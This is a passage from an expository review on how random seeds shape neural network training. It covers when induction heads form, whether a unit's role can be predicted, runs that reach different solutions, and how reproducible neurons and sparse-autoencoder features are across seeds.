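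Making the token dimension a hundred times larger reduces the relative spread only by a third.

The spread is also lopsided, so very late runs should be more common than very early ones. About one seed in twenty has |z| below 0.063, which delays specialization by at least 2.8/C, or 60% of the leading term in the first row. Another one in twenty has |z| above 1.96, which brings specialization forward by only 0.7/C or a little more.

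The timing varies less when there are more heads. Eight heads can separate along a feature in seven independent ways, which all grow at the same rate, and it is unlikely that all seven start close to zero. By the same calculation, the standard deviation falls to about 0.29/C, or 6% of the leading term in the first row.

Since the initial weights determine z, someone who knew the feature could calculate a run's delay before training. This works best at low learning rates. At somewhat higher rates, noise from the random batches also moves the overlaps, so the initial weights alone no longer determine the delay.

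### A law for induction heads

No one can calculate C for a real language model, but the timing may still follow a simple pattern. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for one. They trained models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, with batches of 4 to 512 sequences and contexts of 4 to 2,048 tokens. They also analysed six openly available language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

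To detect induction heads, the researchers gave each model a string of random tokens twice in a row. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that came after that token's first occurrence. They tracked the highest score of any head during training and fitted three straight segments to the curve, for the flat start, the steep rise and the final plateau. They took the bend between the first two segments as the onset.

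For the 35 models that developed induction heads, the onset followed

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · S^0.62),

where U is the number of updates, B is the number of sequences per batch and S is the context length in tokens. With B = 16 and S = 1,024, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23%, but since each update then processes twice as many tokens, the model reads 55% more text before the onset.

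The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the law's accuracy, because both numbers contain the factor B × S, which is known exactly and varies enormously between models. In a harder test, Aoyama and colleagues held out a fifth of the models at a time and used the law, fitted to the rest, to predict the number of updates for those held out. It explained 77% to 93% of the variation.

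They also trained six of the configurations with two more seeds each. The standard deviation between seeds was roughly 2% to 16% of the onset time, although three seeds give only a rough estimate.

| Batch size | Context length | Updates predicted by the law | Average of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
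| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The law captures the overall trend, but its predictions for some configurations are off by more than a third. It overestimates the benefit of larger batches and longer contexts, which levels off. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 made the onset 16% earlier, while the law predicts 40%. Increasing the context length from 1,024 to 2,048 made it 11% earlier, while the law predicts 35%.

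Model size had no significant effect. The estimated exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.125. This interval does not rule out a moderate effect, since at either end a model a hundred times larger would start almost twice as early or as late.

*What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check of the law by another group. Its models had 127 million parameters and a different architecture and tokenizer, and trained on different text with a batch size of 8 and a context of 2,048 tokens. Induction heads formed between about 15 and 30 million words, or 21 to 42 million tokens. The law predicts an onset at 39 million tokens, which is within that range. But the onset should fall near the start of the range, so the prediction may be late by a factor of nearly two.

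The law also assumes that training starts from random weights. Fittschen and colleagues first trained some models on other text, then replaced their tokenizer and reset the weights tied to it. The attention heads kept their trained weights, and these models developed induction heads earlier than models that started from random weights.

An earlier onset doesn't always lead to a lower final loss. With a context of 1,024 tokens and a fixed budget of a billion training tokens, Aoyama and colleagues found that larger batches brought the onset forward, but a batch size of 64 gave the lowest final loss.

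### Conflicting dates in Pythia

Each update of a Pythia model uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. At that batch size, the law puts the onset of induction heads at about 390 updates. But Trott found that previous-token heads in Pythia models appear between 512 and 2,000 updates. Induction heads rely on previous-token heads, so they should not appear first.

Part of the conflict may come from the checkpoints, the saved copies of the model that researchers analyse. Pythia has checkpoints at 256, 512 and 1,000 updates, and every 1,000 after that. A head that becomes noticeable after 600 updates therefore first shows up at 1,000, whereas a fitted bend can fall between two checkpoints.

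The measured onset also depends on how onset is defined. The bend marks where the score starts to rise. Defining onset as the point where the score passes a threshold, or where it rises fastest, gives a later onset for the same curve. Two kinds of head that developed over the same period could then seem to have appeared hundreds of updates apart, in the wrong order.

The figure of 390 is also uncertain. It comes from the fitted law, and since the effects of batch size and context length level off, the true onset may be later. The figure isn't an independent prediction, because the six Pythia models were among the 35 used for the fit. These differences could explain the conflict, but no one has confirmed this. Confirming it would require dating both kinds of head by the same rule in the same runs, with more checkpoints between 256 and 2,000 updates.

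### When no induction heads form

The law gives a time only if induction heads form at all. In experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, they did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, or when the researchers selected text in which only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair of tokens.

To locate the boundary, the team trained 60 models on artificial text with realistic word-pair statistics. They varied two properties:

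- frequency: the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context
- reliability: how often such a token is followed by the same token as before.

Induction heads formed when reliability exceeded roughly

0.156 / frequency^0.378.

Reliability has to be about 37% if 10% of tokens are repeats, but 20% is enough if half are. Reliability matters more than frequency because an induction head is useful only if the earlier continuation predicts the next one well.

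This boundary does not hold for ordinary text. In 64-token passages of the team's web text, about 17% of tokens were repeats and reliability was only 7%, far below the 30% that the formula requires. Yet models trained on this text with a context of 64 developed induction heads. One possible reason is that some passages contain much more repetition than the average.

Repetition alone was not always enough for induction heads to form. In another experiment, the researchers drew each token independently of the previous one, except where they forced a repetition. Even with frequency and reliability both set to 90%, the prefix-matching score showed no induction heads, though other measures detected some copying.

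### Repetition and sequence length

Repetition can also change how long a plateau lasts. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies a task with T tokens, each a vector of d random numbers, in which the model has to attend to the last token and multiply it by a fixed matrix. The paper's simplified model learns only the attention scores and the matrix.

At first, attention is spread evenly, so the last token has a weight of only 1/T in the output. The matrix starts to improve slowly from this weak signal. Once it is partly right, attending more to the last token reduces the error, and more attention in turn gives the matrix a clearer signal. The loss begins to drop after a time of

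(√d · T / 2) · ln(ε · √d · T),

where ε sets how far the loss must fall to count as an escape.

This formula has no term for the seed, because the model has a single attention pattern and no interchangeable units whose differences have to grow.

If the relevant token appears several times in a sequence, it has more weight from the start and the plateau becomes shorter. To see whether this holds in a more realistic setting, Zucchet and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on a similar task, with the relevant tokens placed at random positions and marked by a label. The table shows how the length of the plateau changes, according to power laws fitted to the results.

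| Change | Simplified model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences twice as long | 2.0 times as long | 1.7 times as long |
| Token dimension doubled | 1.4 times as long | 2.4 times as long |
| Relevant token appears twice as often | half as long | 0.57 times as long |

Each effect has the same direction in both models, but its size differs between them and also depends on the optimizer. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent was much slower than Adam, and its plateaus lengthened more quickly as the task became harder. An engineer can therefore use a formula from a simplified model to predict which changes will delay a new ability, but not how long the delay will be.

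Repetition across sequences also shortens the plateau. The researchers replaced the relevant token with one particular token in a fraction p of the training sequences. The simplified model quickly learned to handle that token, which increased its attention to the right position and so helped it learn the other tokens. With d = 64 and p = 0.5, the fitted formula predicts a plateau about a quarter as long, even when the test sequences contain no such repetition. Learning is slower later on, so the advantage is temporary, and more realistic models can overfit to the repeated token.

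Two of these findings seem to contradict those of Aoyama and colleagues. In their language models, longer contexts made induction heads form earlier, whereas longer sequences delay learning here. They suggest that in ordinary text, a longer context supplies more tokens and more repetitions per update but also makes the right token harder to find. At very long contexts, this difficulty may outweigh the benefits, and the law would then fail.

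They also found that passages with more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply but did not significantly change when the rise began. This is compatible with a shorter plateau, since a score that rises more steeply reaches a useful level sooner even if it starts rising at the same time.

### Warnings during training

In the solvable attention model, specialization would be easy to predict. The separation along a feature grows exponentially, so two measurements are enough to predict its later growth. If the separation doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 in five units of time, it will reach 0.32 after another 20, as long as the growth stays exponential.

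It is hard to know which direction to measure. With D = 10,000, the heads initially differ about a hundred times more in directions unrelated to the task than along any one feature, so the total distance between them is almost useless for predicting the split.

For induction heads, researchers know to measure the prefix-matching score, which usually rises before the model gets better at completing repeated sequences. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a separate law to the accuracy of these completions. Under this law, with a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, accuracy starts to improve at about 9,200 updates, roughly three times as late as the score starts to rise. At Pythia's settings, it starts to improve only about 10% later than the score, so large batches may leave little time to react once the score rises.

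Some of this lead arises because accuracy counts a completion as correct only if the right token is the model's first choice, so moving that token from last place to second does not raise accuracy. The token's average rank shows this progress earlier and can be measured without looking inside the model.

Both measures exist because researchers had already found induction heads in other models. Zucchet and colleagues point out that measures of hidden progress can usually be designed only after an ability has appeared somewhere. They cite one alternative, which is to fine-tune existing models on a task and use the results to predict whether larger models will be able to do it.

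The variation between seeds that Catteau and colleagues saw in BERT might serve as a warning even when the mechanism is unknown. But measuring it takes several complete training runs, so the warning could apply only to later models.

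## Can anyone predict which unit takes a role, or which solution a seed will reach?

In small solvable models, one can predict a unit's role from the initial weights, as in the greedy assignment of hidden directions and the competition between frequencies. With language models, researchers have mostly trained several seeds and recorded where a role ends up. If a role nearly always appears in the same layer, one can guess the layer before training begins, but not which head in that layer will take the role, because symmetry gives every head there the same chance.

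### Previous-token heads in 36 runs

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for previous-token heads in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine seeds of each size. The models read sentences from ten English stories, and each head received the score

[A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)] / (n − 1),

where A(i,j) is the head's attention from token i to token j and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. If the three values for a four-token sentence are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the score is 0.8.

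The highest score of any head followed nearly the same course in every run, rising sharply between about 512 and 2,000 training steps. A single smooth curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variance across all seeds and model sizes. That figure is high partly because the score in every run starts flat and then rises, so it does not mean that the onset is known to within 5%. In larger models, the score began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher values.

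The location was less consistent. In the 14M model, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. The model has six layers of four heads, so this narrows the candidates from 24 to eight. If only one head took the role and both layers were equally likely, a guess would be right one time in eight. Across model sizes, the middle layers tended to score highest, but the positions agreed poorly.

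A change of layer matters more than a change of head number, because a head can use the output of earlier layers but not later ones. Runs that place the role in different layers therefore produce different networks. How differently these networks work is unclear, because Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not switch them off to see what they contribute.

### Heads that separate word senses

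*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) looks for heads that attend from an ambiguous noun to the adjective that determines its meaning. For example, "lamb" is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". The paper also compares each head's attention during training with the model's ability to tell the senses apart, measured against human judgements.

In the main run of the 14M model, the best candidates were heads 1 and 2 in layer 3. The 410M model had candidates in many layers, most of them in layers 1 to 4 and some in layers 22 to 24. Switching off the candidate heads made both models worse at separating the senses, especially the 14M model.

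The adjective always came directly before the noun in this test, so an ordinary previous-token head would also score highly. Rivière and Trott therefore inserted phrases such as "kind of" between the two words. Several heads in the 410M model still attended to the adjective, but those in the 14M model did so less well. Part of the apparent word-sense role in the small model may therefore have been general attention to the previous token. Rivière and Trott found the same course of development in all of the 14M model's seeds, which again supports predicting when such heads will appear more than predicting which heads they will be.

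### One task, six sets of heads

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) compared six seeds of a 51-million-parameter model and switched heads off. The model had eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 heads each. It trained on children's stories, some containing a codeword that the model later had to repeat.

To find the heads responsible, Xu recorded each head's output at the moment of recall for 2,000 examples and calculated how many directions the outputs covered. If a share pᵢ of their total squared size lies along direction i, this number is

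exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equally strong directions give a score of 4, and a head whose output hardly depends on the codeword scores near 1. For seed 42, the scores of four heads rose from between 1.6 and 3 to above 20 while the model was learning the task, so the measure identifies heads as they take on the role, not before.

| Seed | Heads identified |
|---|---|
| 42 | layer 0: 3, 6, 14, 15 |
| 271 | layer 6: 1, 10; layer 7: 9, 15 |
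| 149 | layer 6: 2, 5, 6, 7; layer 7: 13 |
| 256 | layer 5: 10; layer 6: 2, 4; layer 7: 6, 13 |
| 123 | layer 5: 5; layer 6: 5, 11; layer 7: 2, 4, 13 |
| 314 | layer 5: 7, 14, 15; layer 7: 0, 5 |

A forecast of "the last three layers" would have been right for five of the six seeds and entirely wrong for seed 42.

To test whether each seed has its own circuit, Xu switched off one seed's heads in another seed's model. The table gives the accuracy at recalling the codeword, at step 4,000 for seed 42 and step 2,000 for seed 271.

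| Heads switched off | Model with seed 42 | Model with seed 271 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| Those found for seed 42 (layer 0) | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| Those found for seed 271 (layers 6 and 7) | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| Random heads in layers 6 and 7 | 84.4% | 51.8% |

Seed 42's model does not need the heads found for seed 271, but seed 271's model does need the layer-0 heads found for seed 42. This result contradicts a figure caption in the same paper, which states that removing another seed's heads has no effect. The measure had missed important heads in seed 271's model.

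Xu concludes that the two models share these four heads. But head numbers are arbitrary, so two runs would rarely settle on the same four of 16 heads. A simpler explanation is that seed 271's model relies on many heads in layer 0, so removing almost any four of them would damage it. Xu's control for that model cannot distinguish these explanations because it used random heads from layers 6 and 7, but a control using random heads from layer 0 could.

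Xu also reports that seed 271's model was more accurate on a harder version of the task (66% against 33%) and links this to its broader circuit. But seed 42's model scored 94% on that version at step 800 and only 22% at step 4,000, so the comparison depends heavily on the training step at which the models are tested.

### Runs that learn different solutions

It takes hundreds of seeds to see whether runs differ in what they learn as well as in which heads perform the task. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. They trained on examples of length up to 35 and tested on length 40. At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, with some runs handling the longer sums well and the others mostly failing.

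When runs split into successes and failures, progress with model size can look more abrupt than it is. Suppose every run scores either 0% or 100%, and a larger model raises the chance of success from 45% to 55%. The average score rises by ten points, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 100%. In the addition experiments, the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually with model size. A cluster of successful runs did appear suddenly once the model had three layers or two heads per layer, but most runs still failed at that point.

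The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, so they do not come only from counting an answer as right or wrong.

Clusters of runs can reflect different learned rules, as in a grammar task where the model had to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary, and a rule based only on word order. On test sentences where the rules disagree, always following the correct rule scores 100% and always following the other scores 0%. With six layers and 80 seeds, most runs reached 100% and some ended at 0%. With three layers, the runs formed a single cluster around 70%, because these models applied neither rule consistently. Relabelling units cannot turn a 0% run into a 100% run, just as it cannot fix the |x| network whose neurons both respond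 to positive inputs.

Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. Training one from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they randomized only the last attention layer and the output layer and continued training on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs of the 500-million-parameter model split into two clusters. One had lost the ability to answer in multiple-choice format, and the other scored at or above chance. All 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around or above chance. The runs of each model shared most of their starting weights, so fully independent runs may differ more.

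The loss on ordinary training text had a single peak across seeds. Someone who monitors only that loss could miss the split.

### Outlier runs

Most complete training runs of small language models end with similar scores. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Only two of the 50 runs had a final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. These were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss.

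The seeds reached similar accuracy but answered some questions differently. The researchers compared each seed's multiple-choice answers with those of seed 0, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ended at about 0.5.

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for early signs of trouble by summarizing the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their average size and spread. They then used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers departed from this sequence long before their scores fell, and later returned to an earlier state.

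How long a run spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy among the 410M runs, but there were only ten runs, and two outliers supplied much of the variation. For the 160M model, which had no outliers, the same method explained 3%. The method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to forecast reliably from an unfinished run, which is too late to save much computation.

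The outliers are failures of training, and nobody has shown that their heads or neurons divided the work differently. The two clusters in the grammar task are better evidence that the seed can determine which working solution a network reaches.

### When does a run settle on its solution?

Frankle and colleagues introduced a test for this in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019):

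1. Train a network for k steps and make two copies.
2. Finish training the copies with different data orders, which gives final weights W₁ and W₂.
3. Measure the error of the networks (1 − α)W₁ + αW₂ for values of α between 0 and 1.

If the error stays low along this straight path, the run had settled on a region of solutions by step k. If the error rises along the way, there is a barrier, and the order of the later data still affected where training ended. *Model Merging* (2026) recounts the main finding that standard image networks pass this test from early in training onwards.

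Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. If we swap the neurons in a copy of the solved |x| network, the copy and the original both have a loss of 0, but the network halfway between them has the averaged neurons described earlier and a loss of 1.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made the test more precise in *The Butterfly Effect* by removing all other randomness. They copied an image network, added a small disturbance to one copy, and trained both on the same data in the same order. When they added the disturbance at the very start of training, changing a single weight or adding noise 0.01% the size of the initial weights was enough to cause a large barrier between the two.

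The same disturbances had much less effect when applied after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, a barrier appeared only if the noise was about 10% as large as the initial weights. Raising the learning rate more gradually, using larger batches and using a wider, shallower network all made the start of training less sensitive, but combining the slower increase with the wider network did not remove the barriers.

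The researchers then reordered the neurons of one copy to match the other as closely as possible. This did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions. The matching method may have missed a better ordering, but the copies' internal activity also differed more when the barriers were higher.

The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially over training. The exponential law for leaving a plateau applies only to small differences along one direction near a symmetric state, not to the whole run.

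These results suggest that the exact solution is hard to predict from the initial weights, because a forecast would have to account for differences as small as one weight. Prediction should be easier after the first percent of training, when the process is much more stable. This evidence comes from image networks. Kwok and colleagues tested language models only in fine-tuning, where stability did not always improve with longer pretraining. A barrier also doesn't measure any unit's role, so the experiment doesn't show whether the division of labour settles when training becomes stable.

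### Separating the initial weights from the data order

A difference between seeds could come from the initial weights or from the data order. The simplest way to separate them uses two sets of initial weights, A and B, and two data orders, 1 and 2. This gives four runs. If they end in two solutions, X and Y, the pattern shows what mattered:

| What decides the solution | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
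| Initial weights | X | X | Y | Y |
| Data order | X | Y | X | Y |
| The combination | X | Y | Y | X |

At least one run should also be repeated exactly, because a difference caused by rounding errors could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the combination.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a larger version with five sets of initial weights and three data orders. Initial weights and data order had similar effects on accuracy on unfamiliar data, but neither affected accuracy on data like the training data. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Dodge and colleagues that also found equal contributions.

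*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) crossed the initial weights and data orders of ten seeds, pretrained all ninety new combinations, and measured how well each model generalized after fine-tuning. It found no sign that some initial weights or data orders are better in general. A seed's original score predicted neither how well its initial weights did with other data orders (correlation −0.12) nor how well its data order did with other initial weights (0.02).

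The researchers read this as evidence that the combination matters. But each combination had only one run. If tiny disturbances can change the outcome, as Kwok and colleagues' results suggest, an exact repeat of a good combination might score differently. Several runs per combination would show how much of the apparent effect is repeatable.

One group of released 160-million-parameter Pythia models was supposed to differ from the original only in initial weights, and another only in data order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that, based on early checkpoints, the first group had the same initial weights and data order as the original. Yet by the end of training, these models' weights were about as far from the original's as those of the models with a different data order.

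This mistake affects *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which used the separated 160M runs to study how different kinds of text contribute to learning and concluded that data order may matter slightly more than initial weights. If the runs labelled as having new initial weights were really near-repeats of the original, that comparison does not measure the effect of initial weights. The mislabelled models are also an accidental repeat experiment. They suggest that retraining a language model with the same initial weights and data order can also produce final weights far from the original's, although distance between weights does not show whether the heads took on different roles.

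### Why initial overlaps do not yet predict roles in language models

Researchers can predict a unit's role from its initial overlap with a feature only if they know the feature's direction before training. In modular addition, they can list every possible frequency in advance. But in a language model, the word vectors start out random. The direction that will later separate "lamb" as food from "lamb" as an animal does not yet exist, so nobody can measure how well an attention head is aligned with it.

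The layers also change together. An induction head has nothing definite to align with until a previous-token head has formed, and Trott found that the previous-token head's layer can vary between seeds. Interaction between heads in the same layer makes prediction harder still. When Singh and colleagues ranked induction heads, the order did not simply follow how fast each head learned alone.

Even a correct early forecast may not last, because units can change roles, as heads did in the small language model that memorized token combinations. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, found that the training method can also reorganize a finished solution. They trained networks on modular addition with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. To estimate how many of these shared the work, they took the size aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated

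(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ².

The effective number of active neurons is 10 when ten neurons are equally strong and the other 246 are silent. With Adam and a common form of weight decay, it was about 154. Rescaling the gradients so that every neuron's incoming weights received a gradient of equal size raised it to 254, though the networks still used the same periodic method of addition. The number varied much more between training methods than between seeds, so one can forecast this property of the solution without knowing the seed.

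Predicting which neurons would drop out was harder. When the ordinary networks first fitted their training data, all neurons had outgoing weights of nearly equal size. The weights became unequal later, as the networks learned to solve new sums. This happened only if the same neurons kept receiving small gradients. When Sager and colleagues shuffled the gradient sizes among the neurons at every step, nearly all neurons stayed in use.

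Finally, the researchers copied a trained network and continued training one copy with each method. The division of work barely changed in the copy that kept the original method. In the copy switched to equalized gradients, almost the whole layer was sharing the work within 300 passes through the data, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. The initial weights alone could not have predicted this difference, because the two networks were identical until the switch.

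## Which interpretability findings survive retraining with a new seed?

The claim "head 5 in layer 3 attends to the previous token" is about one trained network. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so after retraining with a new seed, head 2 may attend to the previous token instead. The claim "some head attends to the previous token by step 2,000" doesn't depend on the numbering, so anyone can test it on another run.

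### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott asks what it means for two networks to contain "the same" part. He borrows an approach from neuroscience, where researchers compare cells by their function, gene activity, timing and connections. For neural networks he proposes five kinds of correspondence:

| Kind | Example of a claim about several runs |
|---|---|
| Function | Every run has a head that attends to the previous token. |
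| Position | The head is about halfway through the layers. |
| Development | The head appears after about 2 billion training tokens. |
| Relation | The head supplies an induction head in a later layer. |
| Configuration | Heads with this job occupy the same region of weight space. |

To count as the same part, two heads must at least have the same function, wherever they are and whenever they form. The other four kinds of agreement add information, and a finding can hold for some of them and fail for others. In Trott's experiments, previous-token heads agreed much better across seeds in timing than in position. Induction heads do well on four of the five kinds. They occur in models of many sizes, form at similar times and relative depths, and by definition work with previous-token heads.

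A claim about configuration has to allow for reordering, since permuted copies of one network can be far apart in weight space.

Trott argues that a theory of generalization is worth having even if automated tools can soon find the relevant circuit in any new model and nobody has to guess whether an old finding carries over. The theory would explain what makes two models alike, which Trott considers a sign of progress in its own right. Automated tools would also produce a huge number of descriptions, and researchers would need common terms to compare them. Current circuit-finding methods are often unreliable, so researchers can't yet depend on them to replace such a theory.

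A claim about head 5 in layer 3 is good enough for a safety check on one deployed model, as long as nobody retrains the model. Someone might also argue that interpretability in general should study individual models rather than general laws. Trott accepts that generalization would not matter in that case, but he thinks most work in the field aims at general claims.

### Matching units between two networks

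To compare two runs unit by unit, researchers must first find which units correspond. They run both networks on the same inputs and correlate the activity of each unit in network A with that of each unit in network B. Then they look for the one-to-one pairing with the largest total correlation. This is an assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves without trying all n! pairings of n units.

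Here is a made-up example with three units in each network:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The best of the six one-to-one pairings matches A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total similarity of 1.9. Choosing the largest entry first would pair A1 with B1 and leave two weak pairs, for a total of 1.5. Matching each unit in A to its most similar unit in B would assign B1 to both A1 and A2.

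A3 and B3 have a correlation of only 0.3, but the algorithm pairs them anyway because it has to give every unit a partner. Researchers usually set a threshold and count only pairs above it. With a threshold of 0.7, two of the three units in this example have a counterpart. Researchers also need a baseline for chance, because the best match among several thousand unrelated candidates will still show some correlation.

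Comparing weights instead of activity takes less compute, but it works only if both networks receive their inputs in the same coordinates. In a deep network, the order of the neurons in one layer determines the order of the inputs to the next, so researchers have to align the earlier layers as well.

Some units stay unmatched however good the method is. One run may simply lack a feature that the other has, like the |x| network whose neurons both respond to positive inputs. A feature that occupies one neuron in the first run may be spread over several in the second. Or both runs may represent the same group of features along different directions. Suppose run A has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and run B has features along

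(2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

These directions are also perpendicular and span the same space, so both runs can represent the same information. But the largest cosine similarity between a feature in A and one in B is 2/3, so no feature has a counterpart at a threshold of 0.7.

### Few individual neurons recur

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four, using 100 million tokens of text, and averaged the four correlations. As a baseline, they repeated the search with random mixtures of the other models' neurons. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

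In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, passed the threshold of 0.5. The share was similar in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and higher, at 4.16%, in the small GPT-2 model. The researchers acknowledge that there is no principled reason to set the threshold at 0.5.

The few universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Some responded to a particular letter, one to a comma in the previous token and another to medical text. The universal neurons were inactive most of the time but occasionally responded strongly. A neuron with a close counterpart in one of the other models usually had one in all of them, typically at a similar depth.

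The test only looks for one-to-one matches between neurons, so it misses features that the two models spread over their neurons differently. The result therefore doesn't show that 95% or more of what these models learned was accidental.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through training, again in five models. They appeared early and became more common, especially in the deeper layers, and more than 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Switching them off raised the loss significantly. Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, which may explain part of this effect.

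Large-scale structure seems to recur more reliably. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps the internal organization of a language model trained with four different seeds. The maps had the same overall shape, including a part that the researchers call the "spacing fin". But as the fin developed, a group of tokens split off from the main body in only two of the four runs. The researchers did not examine the additional seeds closely enough to explain the difference.

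### Features depend on the tool's seed too

Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, many researchers study features found by sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's activity into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and reconstructs the original activity from that list. Each number measures one feature, and each feature has a direction in the layer's activity space. In the common TopK version, the autoencoder keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero.

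A sparse autoencoder is also a neural network with interchangeable units and random initial weights. A feature may therefore fail to reappear because either the language model or the autoencoder was trained with a new seed. The next four studies held the language model fixed and changed only the autoencoder's seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders from different seeds on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Each autoencoder had about 33,000 features, and each feature had one vector for detecting it and another for reconstructing it. They counted a feature as shared if both vectors matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this criterion, 42% of the features were shared. On the larger model Llama 3 8B, with 131,000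 features per autoencoder, the figure was 30%.

Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of an average autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had convincing explanations, so a clear explanation is poor evidence that a feature will reappear. For example, one feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature matched to it in another autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10.

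Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, were more optimistic. They matched the features of TopK autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 across all matched pairs. This doesn't mean that 80% of the features were shared. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the most consistent features. Their autoencoders had half as many features as those compared by Paulo and Belrose, who had found that smaller autoencoders agree better.

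Rare features were also less consistent across seeds in Song and colleagues' experiment. Matched pairs of the rarest features had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones. This is a problem for safety researchers if the features they look for are rare.

### What the unstable features are

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, it counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a similar one. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, but few features were near that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

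Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones did, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. They used this ratio because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features also tended to track the surface form of text. Substrings appeared in the automatic explanations of 38.9% of unstable features, compared with 11.3% of stable ones.

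However, the unstable features together occupied a limited region of the activity space, and that region was similar from run to run. The autoencoders seem to have found the same region and divided it along different directions, as in the three-dimensional example above. For these features, a claim about the region is more likely to survive a new seed than a claim about one direction.

Training dozens of autoencoders is expensive, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to identify the stable features from a single run. They trained three autoencoders per setting on Pythia-70M and called a feature stable if it had a counterpart in both of the others. After a billion tokens, the stable share depended strongly on the number of features that could be active at once:

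| Active features per token (k) | Stable features |
|---|---|
| 64 | 64% |
| 128 | 56% |
| 256 | 3% |

At k = 256, most features were hardly ever active, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable.

A simple statistical model then predicted stability from six measurements of one autoencoder. Given a random stable feature and a random unstable one, it ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The figure was 61% when the model used only how often a feature was active. The best single measurement, at 82%, was the average similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same autoencoder. Features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

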